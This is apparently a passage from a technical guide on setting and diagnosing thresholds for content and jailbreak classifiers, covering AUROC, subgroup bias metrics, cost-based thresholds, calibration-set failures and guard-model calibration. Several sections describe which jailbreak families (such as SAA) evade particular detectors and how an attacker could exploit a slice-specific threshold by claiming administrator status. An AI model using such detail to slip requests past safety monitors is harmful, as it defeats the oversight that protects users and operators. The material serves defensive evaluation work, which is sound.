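The criterion is equally lenient towards "yes" in Cases A and B, so an operator would be right to call the classifier too strict in either case. Sensitivity has also fallen in Case B, but not in Case A.

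Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate the practical difference with quality-control inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This usually happens because the inspectors' criterion changes, and remedies for that would fail if their sensitivity were declining instead.

These formulas are useful when a vendor publishes an FPR and a TPR but no scores. They assume that both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation. Suppose instead that the violations in the example have a standard deviation of 2. For the same classifier, the formula then gives a d′ of 2 at a threshold of 1, 2.5 at a threshold of 2 and 3 at a threshold of 3. An engineer who compared two versions at different thresholds could mistake this increase for an improvement. The AUROC is 0.910 at all three thresholds, so an investigator who has the scores should calculate AUROC directly from them.

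The formulas also give no finite value if a test finds no false positives, because Φ⁻¹(0) is minus infinity. One common correction adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false positives, and 1 to the counts of violations and non-violations.

### Comparing a slice with the rest of the traffic

In Case A, the AUROC calculated only within the slice is the same as on ordinary traffic. This correctly shows that some threshold would work for the slice, but it doesn't reveal that the current threshold, shared by all traffic, fails there.

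*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem in a toxicity classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic training comments but only 0.5% of comments overall.

To show how a score can hide such an error, they simulated a model that gave higher scores to all comments containing one of three words. AUROC was 0.93 within each of the three groups, but 0.79 when they pooled the comments. They proposed a "pinned" AUROC, calculated on a sample drawn half from the group being tested and half from all comments. *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019), by the same researchers, reports that this measure can obscure bias unless the proportions of toxic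 and harmless comments are carefully controlled.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) replaced it with three AUROCs that differ in which harmless cases and which violations they compare. In the metrics' names, "subgroup" means the slice and "background" means everything else.

| Comparison | Name | Case A | Case B |
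|---|---|---|---|
| Slice's harmless cases and slice's violations | Subgroup AUC | 0.983 | 0.760 |
| Slice's harmless cases and all other violations | Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | 0.921 | 0.760 |
| All other harmless cases and slice's violations | Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | 0.998 | 0.983 |

A low BPSN AUC predicts false positives in the slice under a shared threshold, and a low BNSP AUC predicts missed violations there. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) points out that the subgroup AUC stays high even if harmless mentions of a word get high scores, as long as toxic mentions score higher. *HateXplain* (2020), a benchmark for hate-speech detection, uses all three measures for posts about ten communities.

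The BPSN AUC can't distinguish the two failures by itself. If the slice in Case A were shifted by 2 points instead of 1, its BPSN AUC would be 0.760, the same as in Case B, but its subgroup AUC would still be 0.983. Investigators often have many harmless cases from a slice but hardly any violations, so they may use violations from elsewhere. The comparison then shows that the shared threshold works badly for the slice, but not whether a separate threshold would work better.

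Borkan and colleagues also measure how far the slice's scores have moved, even if no harmless case has moved past a violation. Their average equality gap for harmless cases is the probability that a random harmless case from the slice outscores one from outside, minus one half. The same calculation for violations gives a second gap. Both gaps are 0.26 in Case A. In Case B, the gap is 0.42 for harmless cases and 0 for violations, so only the harmless cases have moved. *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media* (2021) uses the gaps to detect shifts too small to show up in the AUROCs.

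Borkan and colleagues tested two versions of Perspective API, a public service that scores comments for toxicity, on short template sentences. Each sentence was clearly toxic or clearly harmless, regardless of which identity word it contained.

| Word | Subgroup AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, first version | BPSN AUC, later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| homosexual | 0.98 | 0.43 | 0.91 |

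The first version separated toxic from harmless sentences about gay people almost perfectly. But its BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual" means harmless sentences with that word scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups more often than not. This is Case A with a very large shift. For the later version, the developers added training data to weaken the association between identity words and toxicity, and the shift became smaller but did not disappear.

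The diagnosis changed on real comments. In short comments that mentioned gay people, the first version's scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely, as in a severe Case B. The templates were too simple to reveal this. Label errors may have contributed, since paid raters labelled the real comments, while the templates were toxic or harmless by construction. If 10% of the "harmless" cases in a slice are really violations, an AUROC of 0.983 drops to about 0.93, because the mislabelled violations outscore the correctly labelled ones half the time. The test should therefore use violations and harmless cases from the slice's real traffic, and reviewers should relabel them before the test.

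The number of violations usually limits how precisely the test can estimate the AUROC. With 300 harmless cases and 20 violations from the slice in Case B, the 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.760 runs from roughly 0.65 to 0.87. The interval is wide, but it excludes the 0.983 of Case A. Adding thousands of harmless cases would barely narrow it.

Many slices will probably fall between the two cases. If the harmless messages have a mean score of 1.5 and the violations 3.5, the subgroup AUC is 0.921. Raising the threshold to 3.5 only partly fixes the problem, because it reduces the FPR to 2.3% but also lowers the TPR to 50%.

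### Whether the system can recognise the slice

The repair in Case A needs a separate threshold for the slice, which the system can apply only if it can identify the slice when a message arrives. Language is fairly easy to detect, and the system can look up which customer's application sent a request. Detecting a topic such as "defensive security work" requires another classifier, which will make its own errors. If reviewers could identify the slice only by reading the whole conversation and knowing how it ended, no separate threshold is possible.

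An operator who cannot recognise the slice can only raise the threshold for all traffic. At τ = 3, the slice has the rates it should, but the TPR for violations elsewhere falls from 84.1% to 50%. If the slice is a small part of the traffic, this loss outweighs the gain.

A separate threshold can also help attackers get requests past the classifier, depending on what puts a message in the slice. If an attacker translates a request into the language in Case A, its score rises by 1 along with the threshold, so the classifier catches it as often as before. But if the system assigns users to the slice because they describe themselves as administrators in their account settings, the attacker's request keeps its old score against the higher threshold, and the classifier misses half of such requests instead of 16%.

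### Choosing the threshold from the costs of errors

The ROC curve shows which pairs of true and false positive rates are possible. The best pair depends on how harmful each type of error is and how common violations are. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the best threshold for a classifier that outputs a calibrated probability p, meaning that a share p of the messages with that output are violations.

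Let c_FP be the cost of flagging a harmless message and c_FN the cost of passing a violation, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Flagging a message has an expected cost of (1 − p)·c_FP, because the flag is wrong with probability 1 − p. Letting it pass has an expected cost of p·c_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap when (1 − p)·c_FP ≤ p·c_FN, which rearranges to

p ≥ c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

If the loss from a missed violation is 22 times the loss from a false flag, the threshold is 1/23, or 4.3%, so the operator should flag many messages that are probably harmless. Correct decisions can involve losses too, such as a reviewer's time. Elkan subtracts these from the loss for the wrong decision on the same kind of message, and he warns that all the losses must be measured from the same baseline.

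In the worked example, the scores translate into probabilities through Bayes' rule. With a base rate π, the odds that a message with score s is a violation are

p/(1 − p) = π/(1 − π) · e^(3s − 4.5),

where the last factor is the ratio of the two normal densities at s. With a base rate of 1%, a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 4.3%. So τ = 2 is the cheapest threshold for ordinary traffic if a missed violation costs 22 times as much as a false flag.

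The same score corresponds to a different probability of violation in Case A's slice, where a message has only a 0.2% chance of being a violation at a score of 2 and a 4.3% chance at a score of 3. Calibrating the classifier on all traffic would hide this difference because the slice is too small to affect the average. For Case B, the same calculation gives the lowest total of weighted errors at a threshold of 4. The totals below are for 10,000 messages in the slice, including 100 violations, and count each false flag as 1.

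| Slice and threshold | False positives | Missed violations | Approximate total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, τ = 2 | 1,571 | 2.3 | 1,620 |
| Case A, τ = 3 | 225 | 15.9 | 570 |
| Case B, τ = 2 | 4,950 | 15.9 | 5,300 |
| Case B, τ = 4 | 225 | 84.1 | 2,080 |
| Either slice, no flags at all | 0 | 100 | 2,200 |

A better threshold reduces the penalty for errors by more than half in both slices. But in Case B, the penalty at the best threshold is only about 5% lower than with the classifier switched off for that slice.

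Many developers assign weights to error rates rather than to individual errors, and the two are easy to confuse. Kramár and colleagues weighted the rate of false flags ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks, but if one message in 10,000 is an attack, those weights still treat one missed attack as about as bad as 1,000 false flags. This is because there are far more harmless messages than attacks, so a single false flag changes its error rate much less than a single missed attack does.

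### When the base rate changes

Developers often train classifiers on sets in which half of the examples are violations. A probability that is correct on such a set is far too high for real traffic. Elkan gives the correction. If p is the right probability at a base rate b, then at a new base rate b′ the odds become

p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) · [b′/(1 − b′)] · [(1 − b)/b].

An output of 0.9 on a balanced training set means odds of 9 to 1. With a real base rate of 0.1%, the corrected odds are about 0.009 and the probability is 0.9%. This is below the 4.3% threshold, so the message should pass. That threshold corresponds to an uncorrected output of roughly 0.98, so the classifier should flag only messages that score above that.

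A change in the base rate also moves the best threshold on the raw score. If violations in the worked example fall from 1% to 0.01% of ordinary traffic, the best threshold rises from 2 to about 3.5, which lowers the FPR to 0.02% and the TPR to 29%. The ROC curve doesn't change, since the classifier still ranks messages the same way.

The correction assumes that the proportions of violations and harmless messages have changed but the kinds of messages in each group have not. If users start to ask about a new topic, or attackers adopt a new technique, the score distributions change and the formula no longer holds. The correction also requires the classifier's original outputs to be calibrated. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple type of classifier, tends to rank cases correctly but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For such a classifier, he recommends finding the threshold by trial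 on labelled cases.

Some engineers try to reduce false positives by adding copies of harmless examples to the training set. In Elkan's analysis, changing the number of harmless examples without changing their kind corresponds to moving the probability threshold. He argues that changing the number has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods, and that choosing the threshold explicitly is better. Adding new kinds of harmless example, such as the security questions in Case B, can change the ranking, but his analysis doesn't cover this.

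### What a low AUROC leaves open

Two faults could produce the scores in Case B. The representation may map harmless security questions and attacks to nearly the same vector, or the vectors may differ but the readout does not use the difference, as in the toy case of the administrator's question. For many pairs like hers, the same representation would give an AUROC of 0.5 with the readout that weights only exploit vocabulary and 1 with the readout that weights only signs of intent.

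A high AUROC within the slice shows that a separate threshold would work, but not that the threshold caused the error. The early toxicity classifiers gave scores that were too high because they had learned to associate identity words with abuse. A separate threshold for text containing those words would have compensated for the association without removing it.

To find out which fault caused a low AUROC, the investigator has to fit a new readout to the vectors behind the scores.

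## Checking whether the threshold was set on the right traffic

If some threshold would pass a slice's harmless messages and still catch its violations, the investigator has to find out how the developers arrived at the present one. Developers typically start from a budget α, the share of harmless messages they are willing to flag. They run the finished classifier on a set C of harmless messages, called the calibration set, and choose the threshold that leaves only a share α of the scores above it:

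τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x ∈ C}),

where Q₁₋α is the (1 − α) quantile. With 1,000 messages and a budget of 1%, the threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score. In the running example, where ordinary harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a budget of 5% gives τ = 1.64. The rule uses no violations, so it fixes the FPR on the calibration set, and the TPR is whatever the ranking then allows.

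The rule can fail if the calibration messages differ from those that users send, or if there are too few of them to estimate the quantile accurately. Case A is an example of the first failure. Its harmless messages score 1 on average instead of 0, so with τ = 1.64 the classifier flags 26% of them, five times the budget.

### Curated prompts and real users

Tehabsim and colleagues measured the first failure on detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a language model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. They tested five detectors:

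- MTK stores 1,600 reference prompts, half harmless and half malicious. At each layer of the model it ranks them by their distance from the new prompt, and it flags prompts with an unusual pattern of ranks.
- GradSafe compares the gradients that a prompt produces (the weight changes it would cause in training) with those of safe and unsafe reference prompts.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the model's hidden states.
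- A linear probe, trained on MTK's reference prompts, scores the activations of one layer.
- Windowed perplexity ignores the model's internal state and measures how improbable the wording of the prompt is.

The researchers tested each detector on four open chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published attacks, including SAA, Zulu, AutoDAN and DrAttack. They set one threshold on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and another on about 1,000 real user prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, aiming for an FPR of 5% in both cases. They then measured the FPR on 500 other prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, a second collection of real conversations.

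MTK's FPR stayed close to the 5% budget on Dolly prompts outside the calibration set, but on ToxicChat it was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the chat model. The probe, GradSafe and windowed perplexity also exceeded 5% on ToxicChat with all four models, and HiddenDetect did so with three. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the budget.

If real users' harmless prompts have the same spread of scores as the curated ones, a rise in the false positive rate from 5% to 27.2% means that the real users' prompts score about one standard deviation higher on average, as in Case A. A wider spread around the same mean could produce the same rise, so the investigator should look at both distributions.

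Several checks support the explanation that the curated prompts were the wrong ones for setting the threshold. A threshold set on only 200 prompts will miss its target somewhat by chance, but most combinations exceeded the roughly 9% that chance could plausibly produce. When the researchers cut the ToxicChat calibration set to the size of the Dolly set, MTK's FPR was still lower than with the Dolly threshold. Removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of a jailbreak changed little. Thresholds also carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly.

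Label errors can't explain much of the gap. Even if the detector caught 95% of the attacks mislabelled as harmless, those attacks would have to make up about a quarter of the "harmless" prompts to raise the measured FPR from a true 5% to 27.2%.

MTK and the probe had a further problem, because 300 of their 800 harmless reference prompts also came from Dolly. The researchers kept those exact prompts out of the calibration set, but the rest of Dolly resembles them, so it gets low scores. A developer who calibrates on held-out training data makes the same mistake, because the held-out messages come from the same source as the ones used to train the classifier.

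### What a correct threshold costs

Setting the threshold on real prompts brought the FPR back to about 5% or less for most detectors. The detectors then caught fewer attacks, because much of their earlier success came from a threshold too low for real traffic. The probe is a clear example of this tradeoff. Detection here is the mean TPR over the twelve attack families, and both FPRs are for ToxicChat.

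| Chat model | FPR, Dolly threshold | Detection | FPR, ToxicChat threshold | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 3.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 2.8% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | about 5% | 40.3% |

MTK's mean detection rate with the new thresholds was between 55.4% and 74.2%. An operator who reads a report of 95% TPR and 5% FPR may therefore get only one of the two in practice.

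The detector hardly catches some families, which the averages don't show. For SAA on Llama-2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942. If both score distributions were normal with equal spread, this would mean a TPR of about 72% at an FPR of 5%. The measured TPR was 11.4%. On Llama-3, the AUROC for the same family was 0.918 and the TPR was 0.2%. On a wider set of 850 different harmful requests in SAA's form, MTK caught 11.2% on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3, so the gap isn't specific to one request.

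On Llama-2, when the FPR rises from 5.4% to 7.6%, the TPR for SAA rises from 11.4% to 100%. Most of these attacks score in a narrow band just below the threshold, and only 11 of the 500 harmless test prompts score in the same band. A small change in the calibration sample could therefore move the threshold across it.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, which Tehabsim and colleagues regard as closer to what a deployed system needs, the highest mean TPR of any detector that reads the model's internal state was 41.6%, from the probe on Llama-3. MTK on the same model had the highest mean AUROC of all, 0.962, but caught only 17.4% of attacks. Windowed perplexity had a mean AUROC below 0.6 on every model, yet at the same false-positive rate it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. No internal detector caught more than 9.8% of SAA prompts. Windowed perplexity did poorly on most other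 attack families, so it could only supplement another detector.

### When a strict budget turns one failure into the other

Tehabsim and colleagues divide the missed attacks into ranking failures and operating-point failures. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 has a ranking failure on SAA, where its AUROC is 0.09, so it scores these attacks below almost all harmless prompts. The probe on the same model also has a ranking failure, with an AUROC of 0.586, little better than chance. The paper classes MTK's misses on Llama-2 and Llama-3 as operating-point failures because MTK's ranking is good overall, but the attacks score below the threshold that the budget requires.

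Whether a new threshold would fix the second kind depends on the false positive rate (FPR) the operator can accept. If she can accept 7.6%, she can catch the SAA attacks on Llama-2 by lowering the threshold. If her limit is 5%, no permitted threshold catches them, and the fault is in the detector's ranking, which places the attacks below the few highest-scoring harmless prompts. An investigator should therefore set the acceptable FPR before deciding whether the threshold or the ranking is at fault.

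The pattern was common. At a budget of 5%, 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model had at least one family of 50 or more prompts with an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a TPR below 20%. Without SAA, 9 combinations still did.

These TPRs cover attack prompts whether or not the attack would have worked. The researchers inspected 40 responses that an automated judge had called harmful, and only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm. The attackers also did not try to evade the detectors, so the detectors might miss more prompts from a determined attacker.

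### Changing the reference prompts

A detector like MTK also depends on its reference prompts, which affect the scores themselves. When Tehabsim and colleagues randomly redrew only the reference prompts, MTK's TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% on the same attack prompts. Of all the random seeds they tried, the one in MTK's published configuration gave the highest mean AUROC on three of the four models and the second highest on the fourth. They draw no conclusion about why, but results from a single published seed probably overstate the detector's performance.

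They also replaced 200 of the 800 malicious reference prompts with prompts in the form of SAA, refitted the detector and reset the threshold to the 5% budget. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. Each cell below gives the TPR for SAA, then the mean TPR for the other eleven families.

| Chat model | Original set | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
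| Llama-2 | 4.0%, 61.0% | 0.0%, 55.5% | 70.6%, 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 78.5% | 0.2%, 78.9% | 100%, 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, 47.2% | 35.7%, 41.7% | 32.4%, 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1%, 56.3% | 0.9%, 55.9% | 100%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA-like prompts closed the gap completely but lowered results on the other families by 6 or 7 percentage points. On Llama-2, results on the other families fell about as much with ordinary replacements, so the drop there has little to do with SAA. On Mistral, the SAA-like prompts made everything worse. A developer who adds examples to fix one error therefore has to set the threshold again and recheck every kind of attack. The same applies when adding harmless examples to fix false positives.

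### Too few calibration messages

The mathematics behind the second failure is simple. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, audited intrusion detectors that represent a computer's activity as a graph of processes, files and network connections. Several of these detectors raise an alarm for every item that scores higher than anything seen during a quiet validation period, which is the quantile rule with an apparent false-positive budget of zero.

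The real budget depends on the size of the validation set. Take N_val harmless validation scores and one new harmless score. If they all come from the same distribution and there are no ties, each of the N_val + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest. The new one therefore exceeds the old maximum with probability 1/(N_val + 1), and among N_test harmless items the expected number of false alarms is

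N_test / (N_val + 1).

If a chat service sets its threshold at the highest score among 3,000 harmless messages and then receives a million harmless messages a day, it should expect about 333 false positives a day. If it set the threshold from only 300 messages, it should expect more than 3,000.

Moon and colleagues showed the effect on one trained detector. They kept its test scores fixed, drew smaller and smaller random samples from its validation day, and reset the threshold each time. The median number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464. They present this as an illustration with a single model, so it doesn't measure how often real deployments have this problem. For a second detector, on another machine, most false alarms came from network connections that had never occurred in training, which is an example of the first failure.

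The same reasoning applies to other budgets. If the threshold is the k-th highest of m harmless scores, a new harmless message scores above it with probability k/(m + 1) on average. The actual FPR varies around that average from one calibration set to the next. For a 1% budget, the FPR falls in these ranges:

| Calibration messages | Threshold | FPR in 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd-highest score | 0.1% to 2.8% |
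| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The relative width of the range depends mainly on k, the number of harmless messages at or above the threshold. A budget of 0.1% therefore needs ten times as many messages as a budget of 1% for the same relative precision.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer who wants to be reasonably sure of staying within the budget can choose a somewhat higher threshold. If τ is the k-th highest of m independent harmless scores, the probability that the true FPR exceeds α is at most

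P(Bin(m, α) ≤ k − 1),

where Bin(m, α) is the number of successes in m trials that each succeed with probability α. The developer takes the largest k that keeps this probability below a chosen risk δ. With 1,000 messages, α = 1% and δ = 5%, k is 5, so the threshold is the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth. In the running example, this lowers the TPR from about 75% to 66%, which is the price of certainty. With 10,000 messages k is 84, close to the plain quantile of 100. With fewer than 299 messages, even the highest score doesn't give the guarantee. Limiting one error rate in this way and then minimising the other is known as Neyman–Pearson classification.

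Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, prove a simpler bound for the plain quantile. With m independent safe calibration messages and a target rate q, the FPR is at most

q + √(log(2/δ) / (2m))

with probability at least 1 − δ. For q = 1%, m = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the bound is 5.3%. It is loose because the second term stays the same however small q is, and shrinking that term to 0.1 percentage points would take about 1.8 million messages. For the small budgets of safety classifiers, the binomial calculation is more useful. Neither bound limits the share of missed violations, as Chen and colleagues point out for theirs.

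Both bounds assume that the calibration messages and future messages are independent draws from the same distribution. If that assumption is false, more data doesn't help. A developer could calibrate on ten million curated prompts, get a rate of almost exactly 5% on them, and still flag a quarter of what real users write.

*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) reports the same problem in a system that detects cars with laser scanners and rejects its own uncertain detections. Patel and Jung chose the rejection threshold with Learn then Test, a method that keeps an error rate below a limit with a stated probability. When they treated every recorded frame as an independent case, thresholds chosen at near distance let the error rate exceed the limit at far distance, and thresholds chosen in clear weather did the same in rain.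 In rain, the system still ranked its detections as well as before, so AUROC did not fall, and a developer who monitored only AUROC would have missed the problem.

But frames from one drive resemble each other. When Patel and Jung counted each continuous recording as one case, their two datasets had too few cases to confirm any limit or to show that any transfer had broken it. Repeated messages from the same users weaken a calibration set in the same way.

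When developers know that traffic has changed, they can weight each calibration message by how much more common its kind has become, or set a separate threshold for each slice. Weighting requires a good estimate of the change, and separate thresholds require enough messages in every slice.

Chen and colleagues tried something close to the second. Their detector is trained only on safe text, which it groups into clusters, and it flags messages that lie far from the nearest cluster. Before any correction, it flagged 12% to 92% of harmless text from two domains missing from its training data, depending on the language model. They then rescaled the scores within each cluster, using labels for 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, and the FPR fell to at most 4.1%. The AUROC also rose, from 0.265–0.750 to 0.962–0.990, because rescaling each cluster separately changes how messages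 from different clusters rank against each other. The correction used examples from both new domains, so a third domain could raise the FPR again.

### Tracing the error to its source

The investigator can often tell these faults apart by measuring the FPR at the current threshold on the original calibration set, on new messages from the same source, and on real traffic that reviewers have confirmed as harmless. Suppose the FPR budget was 0.1%.

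| Original calibration set | New messages, same source | Real traffic | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | Someone changed the classifier or the threshold after calibration |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.5% | The calibration set was too small, or the classifier had trained on it |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | The calibration messages don't resemble real traffic |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | The threshold meets its budget, and the budget or a single slice is the problem |

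In a set of 5,000 messages, the two rates correspond to about 25 flags and 5 flags, a large enough difference to tell them apart. The first row is easy to overlook. A new version of the underlying model, or an edit to the guard's prompt, can change every score while the threshold stays the same.

If real traffic turns out to be the problem, the developer can recalibrate the threshold on it, but she has to remove the violations first. Suppose that, in the running example, she treats all traffic as harmless when 1% of it consists of violations, and sets the threshold to flag 1% of messages. Because many of the highest scores belong to violations, the threshold rises from 2.33 to about 2.67. The FPR becomes 0.4% instead of 1%, and the TPR falls from 75% to 63%. At a base rate of 0.01%, the effect would be negligible unless the FPR budget were just as small. Removing everything the classifier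 already flags would make the new threshold too low, because it would also remove the false positives.

### Calibrated probabilities are a separate matter

Setting a threshold on a calibration set is different from calibrating a classifier's probabilities, though the two are easy to confuse. The quantile rule depends only on the distribution of scores for harmless messages, so a classifier with badly calibrated probabilities can meet its FPR budget exactly.

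The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Developers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence (the probability that the classifier gives its own verdict), compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct verdicts, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. ECE can conceal exactly the error that causes complaints. Suppose a guard rates 100 of 1,000 messages 95% likely to be violations, and 40 of them are. It rates the other 900 only 5% likely, and 9 of them are violations. The guard is 95% confident in all 1,000 verdicts and right in 931, so the ECE is only 1.9%. But its flags are right just 40% of the time. An investigator should calculate the gap separately for flagged messages.

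Guard models tested in 2024 did badly even on the pooled measure. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine of them on twelve datasets in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. For user prompts, the average ECE ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for Llama Guard. Most guards were overconfident, and several gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence. On one set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an ECE of 34.9% even though it classified well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and TPR) of 92.8%.

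The standard correction is temperature scaling. Let z be the raw score before the function σ turns it into a probability. Developers divide it by a constant T, which they fit on labelled examples:

p = σ(z / T).

A T above 1 pulls every probability towards 0.5 and so reduces overconfidence. It can't change the verdicts of a guard that flags at 0.5, because z/T is positive exactly when z is. At any other threshold, verdicts change unless the developers also convert the threshold. With T = 3, a guard that still flags at 0.43 now flags every message that it used to score above 0.30, which adds false positives. A guard that still flags at 0.9 now flags only messages that it used to score above about 0.999, so it misses more violations.

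A fitted temperature, like a threshold, depends on the data used to set it. Liu and colleagues fitted T on XSTest, where Llama Guard's ECE fell from 20.5% to 9.4%. Its average ECE over all seven prompt datasets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. For MD-Judge, a guard that classifies responses, the average rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

Hu, in *Safety-Flag* (2026), fitted T on half of a pool of examples from seven benchmarks and tested it on the other half. ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 for six general-purpose open models acting as moderators, a much better result than in 2024. The models were different too, but the match between fitting and test data probably explains much of the improvement. Half of Hu's examples were harmful, so the corrected probabilities would still need adjusting to the lower base rate of real traffic.

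None of this reduced the false positives. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of harmless messages and OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful ones, both before and after scaling, because the decision threshold stayed at 0.5. The four dedicated guards in Hu's comparison flagged fewer harmless messages on average than the general-purpose models did, and their probabilities were better calibrated. Of these guards, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful messages and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

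Some methods called "calibration" do change which prompts a guard flags. Contextual calibration, which Liu and colleagues also tried, divides the probability of each label by the probability the guard gives that label for an empty input. WildGuard gives a prompt containing only a single space a 99.5% probability of being safe. After the division, a threshold of 0.5 would flag every prompt to which WildGuard had originally assigned more than a 0.5% probability of being unsafe. An engineer who used this method to improve the probabilities could cause many false positives.

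### The part of the error that rescaling can't remove

A proper loss shows how much any rescaling can achieve. This is a measure of error whose expected value is lowest when the classifier reports the true probability. One example is the Brier score, the mean of (p − y)², where y is 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless message. Let r(p) be the actual share of violations among messages with the predicted probability p. Then

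mean of (p − y)² = mean of (p − r(p))² + mean of r(p)·(1 − r(p)).

The first term on the right, the calibration part, measures the distance between the stated and actual probabilities. It becomes zero if developers replace every p with r(p). The second term, the refinement part, measures how thoroughly violations and harmless messages are mixed at the same score. An increasing rescaling doesn't change which messages share a score, so it leaves this term unchanged.

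For the guard with 100 flags, the total is 0.0646, of which 0.0317 is calibration and 0.0329 is refinement. Replacing 0.95 with 0.40 and 0.05 with 0.01 removes the calibration part. Temperature scaling alone couldn't lower 0.95 to 0.40, because it never moves a probability across 0.5. The developers would also have to subtract a constant from the raw score, and the guard would then flag nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

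At the cost-based threshold of 4.3% from the earlier example, the corrected guard still flags the same 100 messages, 60 of which are harmless. The harmless messages have the same score as the 40 violations, so removing them without losing the violations requires a readout or representation that separates the two.

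## Testing whether the representation holds the distinction

To find out whether the readout or the representation needs repair, the investigator keeps the model fixed and replaces only the readout. If a new readout on the same vectors h(x) separates the harmless messages from the violations, the vectors already contained the distinction, and the fault lies in the old readout or its training data. If no new readout separates them, the representation is more likely at fault. The test requires the model's internal activations, so it works on a company's own probes and on open guard models, but not on a guard that returns only verdicts through an interface.

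The idea comes from image recognition. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied classifiers that had learned to recognise water birds partly by the water behind them. They replaced only the last layer of each network, fitting the new one on a small set of pictures in which both water birds and land birds appeared equally often against water and land. On pictures of water birds against land and land birds against water, the retrained classifiers did about as well as those produced by methods that retrain the whole network. The original networks had therefore already computed features of the bird itself, but their last layers had relied too heavily on the background.

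### Fitting the new readout

For a slice with a ranking failure, the test has five steps.

1. Collect violations and harmless messages from the slice, with labels that reviewers have confirmed. The harmless ones should include both the false positives and a sample of messages that the classifier let through.
2. Divide them into a training set and a held-out set, and keep all messages from one user, conversation or template on the same side.
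3. Run the unchanged model on every message and store the vector that the present readout uses.
4. Fit a logistic regression to the training vectors.
5. Score the held-out messages with the old and new readouts, and compare their AUROC within the slice and their TPR at an FPR that the operator can accept.

The regression gives message i the probability pᵢ = σ(w·hᵢ + b) of being a violation. With yᵢ = 1 for a violation and 0 for a harmless message, it chooses w and b to minimise

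−(1/n) Σ [yᵢ·log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ)·log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ‖w‖².

The sum penalises low probabilities for the correct label, and the last term keeps the weights small. The investigator picks λ by trying several values on part of the training set.

The held-out set is essential because each vector has 4,096 numbers and there are only 600 training messages. With so many numbers per message, a linear readout can almost always fit any labels without error, even random ones. A perfect result on the training set is therefore no evidence that the vectors contain the distinction.

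As in the threshold test, including messages that the classifier let through keeps the comparison fair. Every confirmed false positive is a case the old readout got wrong, so a new readout would look better on these cases even if it were no better overall.

Suppose the slice is Case B from the threshold test, where the old readout has an AUROC of 0.760. If the new readout reaches an AUROC of 0.95 and its scores are roughly normal, the TPR at an FPR of 2.3% rises from 16% to 63%. In that case, the representation contained much of the distinction, and the old readout used it poorly.

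To tell whether the errors come from the kind of readout or from its training data, the investigator can fit the same kind of readout again on the old data. If the old errors return, the data caused them. The data was also the cause in Kale and Vishwanath's prompt-injection probe, which raised far fewer false alarms after they added harmless look-alikes to its training data.

### When a success is misleading

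A new readout can succeed for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. The simplest control is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure many times to find the range of results that chance produces. With 100 held-out cases of each kind, chance produces AUROCs from about 0.42 to 0.58. A real result should lie well outside this range.

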